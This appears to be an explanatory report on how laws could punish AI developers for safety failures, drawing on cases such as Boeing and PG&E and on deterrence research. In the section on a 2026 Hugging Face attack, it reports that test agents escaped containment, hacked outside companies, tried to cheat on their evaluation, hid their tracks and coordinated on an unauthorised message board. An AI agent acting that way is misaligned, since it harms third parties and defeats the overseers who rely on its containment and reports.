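- **Reckless violations of a ban:** a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would prohibit artificial superintelligence. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.
- **Hacking by AI agents:** a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers criminally liable for failing to implement reasonable safeguards if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* quotes Murphy as saying that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison.
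- **Disobeying an emergency order:** the FRONTIER Act would allow civil or criminal penalties for a company that ignored a government order to suspend or restrict development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams compares testing dangerous AI without safeguards to drunk driving. The comparison supports a broader offence than Slabe's, because the police can arrest a drunk driver before a crash. Deterrence theory also supports a broader offence, since Shavell sees no advantage in the usual practice of punishing failed attempts less severely than acts that cause harm. For catastrophic risks, an offence that required serious harm would share the main weakness of damages, because prosecutors could act only after the disaster.

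The critics' objections mostly concern companies. Khanna's alternative keeps criminal liability for individuals, so an executive who lied to a regulator about a test could still go to prison. Khanna (2004) argues in *Corporate Crime Legislation* that people who want more deterrence should prefer civil liability for companies and more liability for managers, because corporate crime laws sometimes shift criminal liability from executives to the company.

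The two sides therefore agree that no one should go to prison for a late report, and both can accept prison for an executive who fakes a test result. They disagree about whether to convict the company as well. The critics have the better argument on this, unless public blame has more effect than the evidence so far suggests.

The harder disagreement is over whether carelessness should be a crime. One view in legal theory is that criminal law should prohibit conduct with no social value, while civil penalties should discourage the harmful side effects of useful work. Faking a test result clearly belongs in the first group. Releasing a useful model with safeguards that turn out to be too weak fits better in the second, unless the executive responsible knew how weak they were. The Hawley–Murphy bill would go further, since a developer that "had reason to know" of the danger could be guilty of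 a crime even if it never recognised that danger.

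## What must be proved about intent and knowledge?

A regulator with clear evidence that a developer broke a safety promise can still lose the case, because many laws also require proof of what somebody knew or intended. In a large company, the person who breaks the promise, the person who notices and the person who assures the public that all is well may never speak to each other.

Imagine a developer whose framework promises that a network filter will keep its AI agents off the internet during hacking tests. One week, the following happens:

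- On Monday, an engineer switches the filter off because it keeps interrupting a test. He leaves it off.
- On Wednesday, an evaluator sees in the records that an agent has contacted an outside website. She finds this odd but assumes that somebody approved it.
- On Friday, an executive signs a public statement that the company has followed its framework. He hasn't heard from either of them and hasn't asked.

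Suppose a law covers disabling a promised safeguard, failing to act on a warning, and making a false statement of compliance. Who is liable then depends on the mental element, as the table shows. The last column follows the American rule that an employee's offence is generally also the company's.

| Mental element | Engineer | Evaluator | Executive | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable |
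| Negligence | Liable | Probably liable | Liable if a careful executive would have asked before signing | Liable |
| Recklessness | Liable if he realised that agents might get out | Liable only if she realised that something might be seriously wrong | Liable only if he realised that the statement might well be false | Liable if any of the three is |
| Knowledge | Liable | Not liable | Not liable | Liable for the filter; uncertain for the statement |
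| Wilfulness | Liable if he knew that he was breaking the law | Not liable | Not liable | Liable for the filter if the engineer is |

### What evidence would prove it?

Under strict liability, a prosecutor needs little more than the framework, a system log showing that the filter was off, and the signed statement. To prove negligence, the prosecutor must also show what a careful company would have done. Written procedures and training records would help. If the company's own rules required two people to approve any change to the filter, and nobody enforced them, negligence would be fairly easy to prove.

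Recklessness depends on what each person realised at the time. If the engineer had received test results a month earlier in which similar agents tried to reach the internet, he could hardly claim that the danger never occurred to him. For the executive, the best evidence might be the paperwork supporting his sign-off. A checklist with the network filter box left blank would suggest that he saw a gap and signed anyway.

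The engineer's knowledge is easy to prove, because the log records the change under his account and he may have told a colleague about it. Wilfulness is harder to prove. Prosecutors would look for evidence that he was trained on the statute, that the company's lawyers warned him, or that he tried to delete the log, since a cover-up is often better evidence of a guilty mind than anything that came before it.

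A law that punishes only knowing falsehoods may reach neither an executive who says a filter is on without knowing it is off nor an engineer who knows it is off but makes no statement.

### When does a company know something?

Under the American rule, the engineer's knowledge would also count as the company's, since he was doing his job partly for its benefit. It wouldn't necessarily matter that he had disobeyed instructions. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld an antitrust conviction of Hilton Hotels over a purchasing agent's conduct, even though his managers had forbidden it.

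English law is narrower. Prosecutors generally have to show that a senior manager acting within their authority committed the offence, as Slabe explains. An offence by an ordinary engineer wouldn't be enough, so a large company with many layers of management is harder to convict than a small one.

Neither rule solves the problem of a false statement when the relevant knowledge is spread among several people. The best-known American answer comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report any cash withdrawal above $10,000, but it filed no reports. The bank argued that its staff hadn't known the rule applied.

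The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs. If one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew about the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The jury convicted, the court fined the bank $1.24 million, and the appeals court upheld the instruction. It reasoned that companies divide knowledge into small pieces and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

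In the example, this theory combines the engineer's knowledge that the filter was off with other employees' knowledge that the framework required it. The company then knew its statement was false, even though the executive who signed it did not.

The appeals court in *Bank of New England* also pointed to evidence that individual employees knew about the reporting duty, so lawyers dispute how much the result depended on adding together what different employees knew. Later courts have been wary of this collective knowledge theory. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected it as a way to prove that the contractor SAIC had knowingly made false claims to the government. Several courts in securities-fraud cases have also looked for an individual with the required state of mind.

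But a federal judge in California accepted a version of the theory in 2015, when the government prosecuted the utility PG&E after a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. He reasoned that if a company has a legal duty to prevent violations, its employees' combined knowledge can show that it wilfully disregarded that duty. The same reasoning could support a criminal offence based on a duty to follow a frontier AI framework.

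The theory that a company knows whatever its employees collectively know can go too far. A developer with thousands of employees would then know almost everything about its models, including facts that nobody had any reason to connect. If courts reject the theory completely, however, a company gains by keeping its engineers from sharing information with executives. A sensible compromise would count only the facts that employees had a duty to pass on. For example, an evaluator's observation of unexpected internet traffic would count if the company's procedures required her to report it.

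Wilful blindness is another way to prove knowledge, but it requires more than carelessness. Under a test the Supreme Court set out in 2011, a person must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. An executive who suspected that the filter was off and told his staff not to send him the logs until after the launch would probably meet that test, while one who didn't think to ask would not.

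### Why Boeing paid but its pilot went free

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how differently a company and an individual can fare over the same alleged deception. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. US prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the aviation regulator about how the software worked.

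In a January 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator and agreed to pay about $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty, and most of the rest was compensation for airlines and the victims' families. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the terms.

Prosecutors then charged one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, with fraud. In 2016 he had written to a colleague that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", after seeing the software behave unexpectedly in a simulator. Prosecutors argued that he had learned the truth and kept quiet. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about a major change to the software and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

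The two outcomes are less contradictory than they look. Boeing had good commercial reasons to settle, including the risk that a conviction would endanger its government contracts, and because it settled, no jury examined the evidence against it. Forkner, who faced prison, went to trial, where the government had to prove what he personally knew.

The case against Boeing didn't end in a conviction either. In 2024 the Justice Department said the company had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then reached a new settlement, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

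### Three ways to make proof easier

One way to hold a senior executive liable is to stop requiring proof of what they knew. American courts do this in a few fields under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), which concerned a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or misbranded. The jury couldn't agree on whether the company was guilty but convicted its president, Joseph Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction without any proof that he knew about the shipments.

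The Court explained the doctrine further in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses, told Park, and later found rodents in another. Park said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Court held that an officer could be guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so, unless he was powerless to prevent it.

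Under such a rule, the executive in the example would face a serious risk of conviction if he was in charge of testing. The prosecutor would need to prove the executive's position, his authority over the filter and the violation. His best defence would be that he had ordered daily checks and an employee had faked the results.

The doctrine has usually carried light punishment. Park's fines totalled $250. But prison is possible. In 2016 an appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg company executives whose products had caused a salmonella outbreak. They had pleaded guilty, but the government accepted that they hadn't known the eggs were contaminated. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare and regulatory offences with modest penalties. Legislators could probably use the doctrine for a minor AI safety offence, but it would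 be a poor basis for a 20-year sentence.

Another approach is to make executives personally certify what their company reports. Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its periodic financial reports. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so wilfully, the maximums are 20 years and $5 million.

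A certificate makes it harder for an executive to claim the subject was somebody else's job, but the prosecutor still has to prove knowledge. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. In 2009 a state judge, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found that he had taken part and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

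The wording of the certificate therefore matters. The executive in the example could honestly certify that, to his knowledge, the company had followed its framework, but not that he had reviewed the filter's logs and asked the testing team about any unexpected traffic. Section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley already does something somewhat similar by requiring officers to certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have recently evaluated those controls. If an AI law copied that approach, the executive would have to either make those checks or knowingly sign a false statement.

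Legislators can also remove an element of an offence that makes convictions harder to win. Britain made it a crime in 2002 for individuals to "dishonestly" agree to fix prices, share markets or rig bids, with up to five years in prison. Defendants could therefore admit the agreement but argue that they hadn't been dishonest. Two directors of water-tank companies did roughly this in 2015, saying that they had been trying to protect their businesses and employees, and the jury acquitted them.

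By then Parliament had dropped the word for agreements made from April 2014. A prosecutor must still prove that the person agreed to a prohibited arrangement, so the offence isn't strict liability. Parliament also protected people who acted openly, for example by telling customers about the arrangement before they bought anything.

The change would matter in the AI example if a law punished anyone who "dishonestly" disabled a promised safeguard. The engineer could say that he was trying to finish a useful test and saw nothing dishonest in it. Without that word, switching the filter off on purpose would be enough. But ten years after the British change, prosecutors hadn't secured a conviction under the new version, so proving dishonesty may not have been their main obstacle.

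### Honest but careless statements

The required mental state also affects civil penalties. SB 53's ban on false statements of compliance doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The exception covers a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. The executive in the example acted in good faith, but he probably wasn't reasonable in announcing that the company had complied without checking with anyone in charge of testing. If the head of testing had shown him a convincing but false report that the filter was on, his statement would look much more reasonable. A court might still have to decide whether the company can claim good faith when one of its engineers knew the truth. In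 practice, the exception makes SB 53's ban on false statements close to a negligence rule.

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), instead prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the report it must publish with each new model. It has the same exception as SB 53 for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception adds little here, since a developer that knows a statement is inaccurate will rarely be acting in good faith.

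If the executive's statement appeared in such a report, the company would have a strong defence under the federal bill. The government would have to prove that the company knew the statement was false, which would raise the dispute over collective knowledge again. California's Attorney General could avoid that dispute by arguing that the executive should have asked.

Another part of the federal bill is stricter. A very large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire an independent verification organisation to assess its safety measures and report to the government on the results. The bill sets a civil penalty for any material misrepresentation or omission in that report, and this clause doesn't contain the word "knowingly". The assessor breaks the equivalent rule only if it acts knowingly.

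The bill also requires the lead assessor to sign a certificate that the assessment is accurate and complete. It doesn't require the developer's chief executive to sign one in the report that follows. Requiring that signature would be a simple way to make sure that a senior person reads the assessment.

### When no human intended the act

In the example, at least one person deliberately broke a rule. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to treat as a crime because there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted it to happen.

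OpenAI was evaluating experimental models with reduced safeguards, a common way to find out how dangerous a model can be. Agents running on the models escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General. Slabe reports that the agents also hacked at least one other company, and that they were trying to cheat on the evaluation and cover their tracks.

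The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's own August report described agents that persisted with apparently impossible tasks and adopted each other's goals.

The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI described the episode as evidence that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". This is a good defense against a hacking charge, since the main US hacking law generally requires intentional access to a computer without permission, but a much weaker one against a charge of carelessness, because the company chose how to contain and watch the agents.

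The evidence of negligence is fairly strong. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A plaintiff could therefore cite a better precaution that the company's staff had already identified.

California's complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Which of the two happened is still disputed, and recklessness depends on it. Employees may have been reckless if they saw and understood the signs but carried on, whereas the company was at most negligent if nobody noticed them. Messages and alerts from those weeks should help settle the question, if investigators can get them.

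The state also says that OpenAI acted "knowingly", but this refers to developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A developer can know that a safeguard is missing without knowing that an attack will follow. OpenAI can point out that the victim's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. California answers that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

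However, a general warning doesn't prove much about a particular test. The same problem affects a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that all five companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and quotes executives' predictions of catastrophe. But a chief executive who says AI may destroy civilisation hasn't admitted knowing about a flaw in a specific test environment.

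Past cases suggest that specific warnings matter most. Just Security compares three of them:

- **Ford:** Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Ford Pinto. They said that its executives had known about the dangerous fuel tank, but the jury acquitted the company.
- **A self-driving car in Arizona:** after the car killed a pedestrian, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.
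- **Marjorie Knoller:** her dogs killed a neighbour in California after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, although she hadn't meant anyone to die.

OpenAI's position before July probably lay between Ford's and Knoller's. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 or more losses of control OpenAI admitted to California are self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. They help prove recklessness over the Hugging Face attack only if OpenAI knew about them beforehand. They would be much more damaging in a case about a later escape, because OpenAI could no longer say it hadn't realised its agents might get out. Other developers have also read about the attack, so they would find that defence harder too.

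### Should an AI agent's conduct count as its company's?

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, argues that the law is out of date in assuming that a company can act only through people. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he would have courts treat the system's conduct as the company's, much as they treat an employee's, so prosecutors would not have to find a guilty employee. Slabe calls the proposal "an elegant repair" because prosecutors could use the existing rules on corporate crime.

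The main argument for this approach is consistency. If 700 OpenAI employees had spent two and a half days hacking into Hugging Face to improve a test result, prosecutors could have charged the company. It would be odd if a company could reduce its criminal liability by having software do the same work.

Slabe nevertheless has three objections. The first is that a developer's precautions wouldn't affect its guilt, so one that had built an excellent test environment would be as guilty as one that had barely tried. This is already true of American companies whose employees commit crimes despite good training. Prosecutors do consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it, but that might not reassure a careful developer much.

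The second objection is that most crimes require a state of mind, which an AI system does not have. Diamantis would let courts infer the company's mental state from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe replies that such a pattern may be difficult to prove, and that METR has described how complex and expensive the investigation would be. Hugging Face might be one of the easier cases, since hundreds of agents took part and left messages that investigators could read. If a single agent did something harmful once, there would be no pattern from which to infer intent.

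Slabe's third objection is that prosecutors would still have to fit the agents' behaviour into an offence designed for humans, so he would base a new offence on the harm instead. For hacking, prosecutors would need to show something equivalent to intentional access. OpenAI could also argue that it had lost control of the agents by the time they attacked, and that it did not benefit from the attack. A court could answer the first argument by asking who controlled the agents when the test began, but it would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of "benefit" to answer the second.

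## Which sanctions have changed companies' conduct in other industries?

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to measure whether their penalties work, so the best evidence comes from older fields of regulation, such as workplace safety, pollution and price-fixing. That evidence is strongest for inspections and less consistent for punishment. There seem to be few direct tests of whether a criminal conviction deters a company more than a civil penalty does.

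### What the studies show when combined

The meta-analysis *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) averaged 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. It compared four approaches: passing a law, punishing offenders, regulatory policy (which includes inspections), and a combination of these. Regulatory policy was the only single approach that reduced offending by companies to a statistically significant degree, and it did so only in some types of study. Combined measures had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

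*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, gives more detailed figures. The table shows its results from studies that compared companies without following them over time. A positive number means less offending.

| Approach | Number of estimates | Average effect on companies | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | 5 | 0.02 standard deviations | Narrowly missed |
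| Punishment | 10 | Correlation of 0.08 | No |
| Regulatory policy, by amount | 18 | Correlation of −0.06 | No |
| Regulatory policy, present or absent | 8 | 0.87 standard deviations | Yes |
| Several approaches together | 6 | Correlation of 0.11 | Yes |

These effects are mostly small. A correlation of 0.11 means combined measures account for only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The two results for regulatory policy also contradict each other. One likely reason is that inspectors visit the companies they already suspect, which can make inspections appear to cause violations. Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation might also provoke some companies into defiance, but they call this conjecture.

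Punishment could still deter companies despite its weak result. Corporate offenders generally face a low risk of detection, and their fines are often smaller than the harm they cause. Many of the studies may therefore have tested an expected sanction too small to deter anyone, as the theory of fines would predict. Simpson and colleagues also put arrests, fines and the likelihood of prosecution in a single category, so their average can't show whether criminal punishment works better than civil punishment.

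Readers have good reasons to be cautious about all these averages. Older studies and those with weaker designs tended to find stronger deterrent effects. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which appraises research reviews, expressed high confidence in the 2014 review but low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues. Some of the reviewers later criticised the method themselves. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their data to show that pooling studies is problematic when researchers mean different things by corporate crime. For example, an average effect across studies of late pollution reports and secret price-fixing agreements may not describe the effect on either well.

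In their review, Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend a mixture of measures, including consistent inspections and some help or education for the industry. This resembles "responsive regulation", an approach associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions if a company doesn't cooperate. Braithwaite praised the review in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but acknowledged that the available studies limited most of its tests. Legislators can't determine from the review which mixture to choose.

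### Inspections and bad publicity

Studies of a single measure can be more informative, especially if the companies that face it are chosen at random. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing inspected workplaces with others can be highly misleading because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, the injury rate at a factory inspected after an accident might fall the next year even if the inspection had no effect.

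California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen for these inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) reported to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation (insurance that pays injured employees). The researchers found no effect on sales, employment, wages or the companies' survival.

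The study is strong evidence that inspections can make workplaces safer without much cost to business. But an inspector can give advice, order repairs and start the process that leads to a fine, and the study can't separate the effects of these. It also measured the effect only on workplaces that were inspected, whereas a regulator would hope to influence the others too.

Publicizing one employer's penalty may influence other workplaces. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose proposed penalties were at least $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared how other workplaces responded to penalties just above and just below that threshold. An employer facing a $41,000 penalty has probably behaved much like one facing $39,000, but normally only the first would receive a press release, so differences in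 the responses could be attributed to the publicity.

After a press release, other workplaces improved their compliance substantially and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement. Johnson found evidence that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers, such as demands for better conditions. In a summary of the research, the American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could make press releases less effective.

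OSHA could issue a damaging press release only because it had already inspected the workplace and found serious violations. Johnson's result is a reason to publicise inspection findings, but an agency that stopped inspecting would soon have few violations to publicise.

### Fines for pollution

Pollution gives a better test of fines, because American factories with water permits regularly report what they discharge. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine against a pulp or paper mill reduced violations by mills across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills improved almost as much as the one that paid, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

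The effect of the fines is surprisingly large, partly because most mills already complied most of the time, so a small drop in the number of violations is a large percentage drop. Regulators also don't issue fines at random. A state that starts fining mills may be getting stricter in other ways, and it is hard to separate the effect of the fines completely from the effect of those other changes.

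How fines increase for repeat offenders also matters. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (2020), by Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer, examines American air-pollution rules that subject plants with repeated or serious violations to closer attention and higher fines. It estimates that removing this escalation would increase the damage from pollution by 164%. That figure comes from a model of how plants decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment, not from an experiment. It still suggests that New York and Illinois were sensible to set a higher maximum for later violations, and that California may have weakened SB 53 by removing its own.

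### Prison for price-fixing

Price-fixing is one of the few corporate offences for which the United States regularly imprisons executives. The maximum sentence rose from three years to ten in 2004. Sentences averaged about eight months in the 1990s and about 20 months in the 2000s.

There is some evidence that the threat of prison influenced executives. Scott Hammond, then a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, said that investigators had found international cartels that stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison there. Cartels risked large fines in Europe too, so fines alone don't easily explain why these cartels avoided the United States. However, Hammond was a prosecutor defending his department's policy, and cartels in the United States also risked paying their customers triple damages, which may also have deterred them. Other companies, including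 car-parts manufacturers that prosecutors investigated in the 2010s, fixed prices in the United States despite the longer prison sentences.

An older study points to damages instead. *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1981), by Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak, found that bakers in American cities reduced their profit margins on white bread when the Justice Department increased its enforcement against price-fixing. The researchers attributed this mainly to the risk of damages claims by customers, which often follow a government case, rather than to the criminal penalties. But until the end of 1974, price-fixing was a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $50,000, and judges seldom sent anyone to prison, so the study can't show what a serious risk of prison would have done.

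Comparing criminal and civil enforcement fairly would be difficult. Prosecutors usually choose the worst cases, so a convicted company might reoffend more often than one that paid a civil penalty, even if the conviction improved its conduct.

Another weakness of the research on managers' personal liability is that some of the studies Simpson and colleagues reviewed asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation. A manager who says they would obey the law may behave differently when a bonus depends on breaking it.

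### Corporate manslaughter in Britain

Britain has tried to make it easier to convict companies whose negligence kills someone. Under the old law, prosecutors had to find one senior person, usually a director, who was personally guilty of manslaughter. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 instead requires them to prove that a gross breach of the company's duty of care caused the death, and that the way senior managers ran its activities was a substantial part of that breach.

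*The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (Roper, 2022) collects the cases under the Act up to April 2021. They compare with cases under the old law as follows.

| | Old law | 2007 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations prosecuted | 30 | 42 |
| Organisations convicted | 8 | 29 |
| Conviction rate | 27% | 69% |
| Average fine | About £35,500 | Just over £300,000 |

The Act improved on the previous law, but mainly in cases against small companies. About 86% of the convicted companies had a turnover of £10 million or less. The first, Cotswold Geotechnical, employed eight people and went into liquidation after its conviction. CAV Aerospace, with a turnover of £73 million, was the only large company convicted. Five of the 13 defendants that escaped conviction were large or very large.

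Critics often blame the need to prove that senior managers were involved. Roper thinks the difficulty of investigating and enforcing these cases matters more, and points out that large organisations can afford better lawyers. One public hospital trust spent nearly £500,000 on its successful defence, more than the average fine. Both explanations are plausible and reinforce each other, because a well-funded defence can better exploit a vague legal test.

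Corporate manslaughter cases have remained rare. *Deadly Oversight* (Holder, 2024) reports that the prosecution service for England and Wales had counted 32 guilty verdicts in 43 cases by June 2024. Some fines have grown. Ward Recycling paid £1.75 million for corporate manslaughter in 2024, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026). Since June 2026, prosecutors have also been able to prosecute a company after a death under the broader rule on senior managers' offences.

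Whether the Act saves lives is unclear. Kingsley Napley calls its effect on businesses "transformative", but offers no data on deaths. There were 247 deaths at work in Great Britain in 2006–07, before the Act, and an average of 145 a year over the decade to 2021. But deaths had already been falling for many years, and manufacturing and mining, which are relatively dangerous, had shrunk.

Holder, a safety campaigner, gives some of the credit for safer building sites to the threat of prison for individual bosses. Construction deaths fell from 151 in 1990 to 51 in a recent year, but he can't separate the effect of that threat from the effects of better equipment, training and inspections. The Act doesn't allow individuals to be imprisoned, but prosecutors can use other laws against them. A manager at the animal-feed company Greenfeeds received 13 years in prison after two workers drowned. Such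 cases are unusual. Northumbria University's *Corporate Manslaughter cases* reports that in the first 25 convictions under the Act, a director or manager was also convicted of manslaughter in only two, although a director was convicted of a lesser safety offence in ten.

### Pacific Gas and Electric

The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), whose prosecution raised the question of collective knowledge, received civil and criminal sanctions after its fatal gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno in September 2010.

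In April 2015, California's regulator imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E over the San Bruno blast. Shareholders had to bear the whole cost, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015). PG&E had to spend $850 million on gas infrastructure, refund $400 million to customers and pay a $300 million fine to the state (Insurance Journal, 2015). Administrative judges had recommended a smaller total penalty but a much larger fine, of $950 million. The regulator's president argued that a larger fine would raise customers' bills.

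The criminal fine was far smaller. In August 2016 a jury convicted PG&E of five wilful violations of pipeline safety law and one count of obstructing the investigation. Federal law allows a fine of twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, which prosecutors had put at $562 million and $1.13 billion respectively. The judge ruled that the loss would be too complicated to calculate (KTVU, *PG&E ordered to pay $3M, run safety campaign*). Prosecutors then dropped the calculation based on gain while the jury was deliberating, and the maximum fell to $6 million (Insurance Journal, 2016). PG&E paid $3 million, less than 0.2% of the regulator's penalty.

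The court also put PG&E on probation for five years, the longest term available. The company had to set up a compliance programme under an independent monitor, advertise its crimes on television and in newspapers, and complete 10,000 hours of community service, 2,000 of them by high-level employees (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *PG&E Ordered To Develop Compliance And Ethics Program*). Some of the monitor's terms, set out by the U.S. Department of Justice (2017), repeated improvements that the regulator had already ordered. The regulator's penalty therefore funded safer pipelines, while the criminal case added publicity and independent monitoring.

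PG&E was still on probation in November 2018 when its electrical equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. It paid the maximum fine of $3.48 million, according to KQED's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to Involuntary Manslaughter in Deadly Camp Fire*. No executive faced charges. Sierra News Online's *PG&E pleads guilty to 84 deaths stemming from 2018 Camp Fire* reported that a trust for victims of this and other wildfires was worth more than $13 billion. Compensation cost PG&E thousands of times more than the criminal fine. Claims from the fires had already driven the company into bankruptcy in 2019.

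But neither the earlier penalties nor the prospect of huge damages had prevented the fire. PG&E started at least 31 wildfires during its five years of probation, which ended in January 2022, and those fires killed 113 people, according to a count by the supervising judge, William Alsup, reported by NBC Bay Area. Alsup wrote that the company had gone on "a crime spree". "We have tried hard to rehabilitate PG&E," he added, but "I must acknowledge failure" (quoted in KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*).

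This doesn't prove that probation had no effect. The original convictions concerned gas pipelines, whereas power lines caused the fires, and drought made fires more likely and more destructive. PG&E might have started more fires without court supervision. But the case shows that five years of such supervision can't be relied on to make a large company safe. Around the time probation ended, PG&E also received a state safety certificate because it had met the statutory requirements (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*), even though a judge considered the company a menace.

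### Would the same sanctions work on AI developers?

Inspections would probably help most where an inspector can check a simple fact, such as whether a developer ran a promised test or left a network filter switched on. Judging whether the test would detect a dangerous ability is much harder. Workplace inspectors rely on decades of injury records and know what an unsafe machine looks like, while AI inspectors would have no comparable record. The technology also changes quickly, so an inspector who came once a year could miss several new models.

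The 9% fall in injuries shouldn't be treated as a forecast for AI, because it mostly reflects fairly common accidents, and measures that prevent those may do little about rare disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had wrongly taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its industrial processes were safe. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by taking a fall in harmful chatbot answers as a sign that its agents couldn't escape a test environment.

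Researchers also could not easily repeat the Californian study with AI developers, because it needed 818 workplaces. If six large developers each had one serious incident a year, a 9% reduction would lower the annual total from 6 to about 5.5, a difference nobody could distinguish from chance. Legislators will have to choose AI penalties without good statistical evidence of how well they work, probably for many years.

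The findings on publicity and fines depend less on the number of companies. Bad publicity could matter a lot to a developer that fears losing researchers to its rivals. A press release would add little after a famous incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but it could draw attention to a skipped test that only a few employees knew about. Every developer would also hear about a rival's fine, but they would become more careful, as the paper mills did, only if they expected the regulator to catch them too. A paper mill's reports show how much pollution it discharged, but nothing comparable routinely shows whether an AI developer followed its safety framework.

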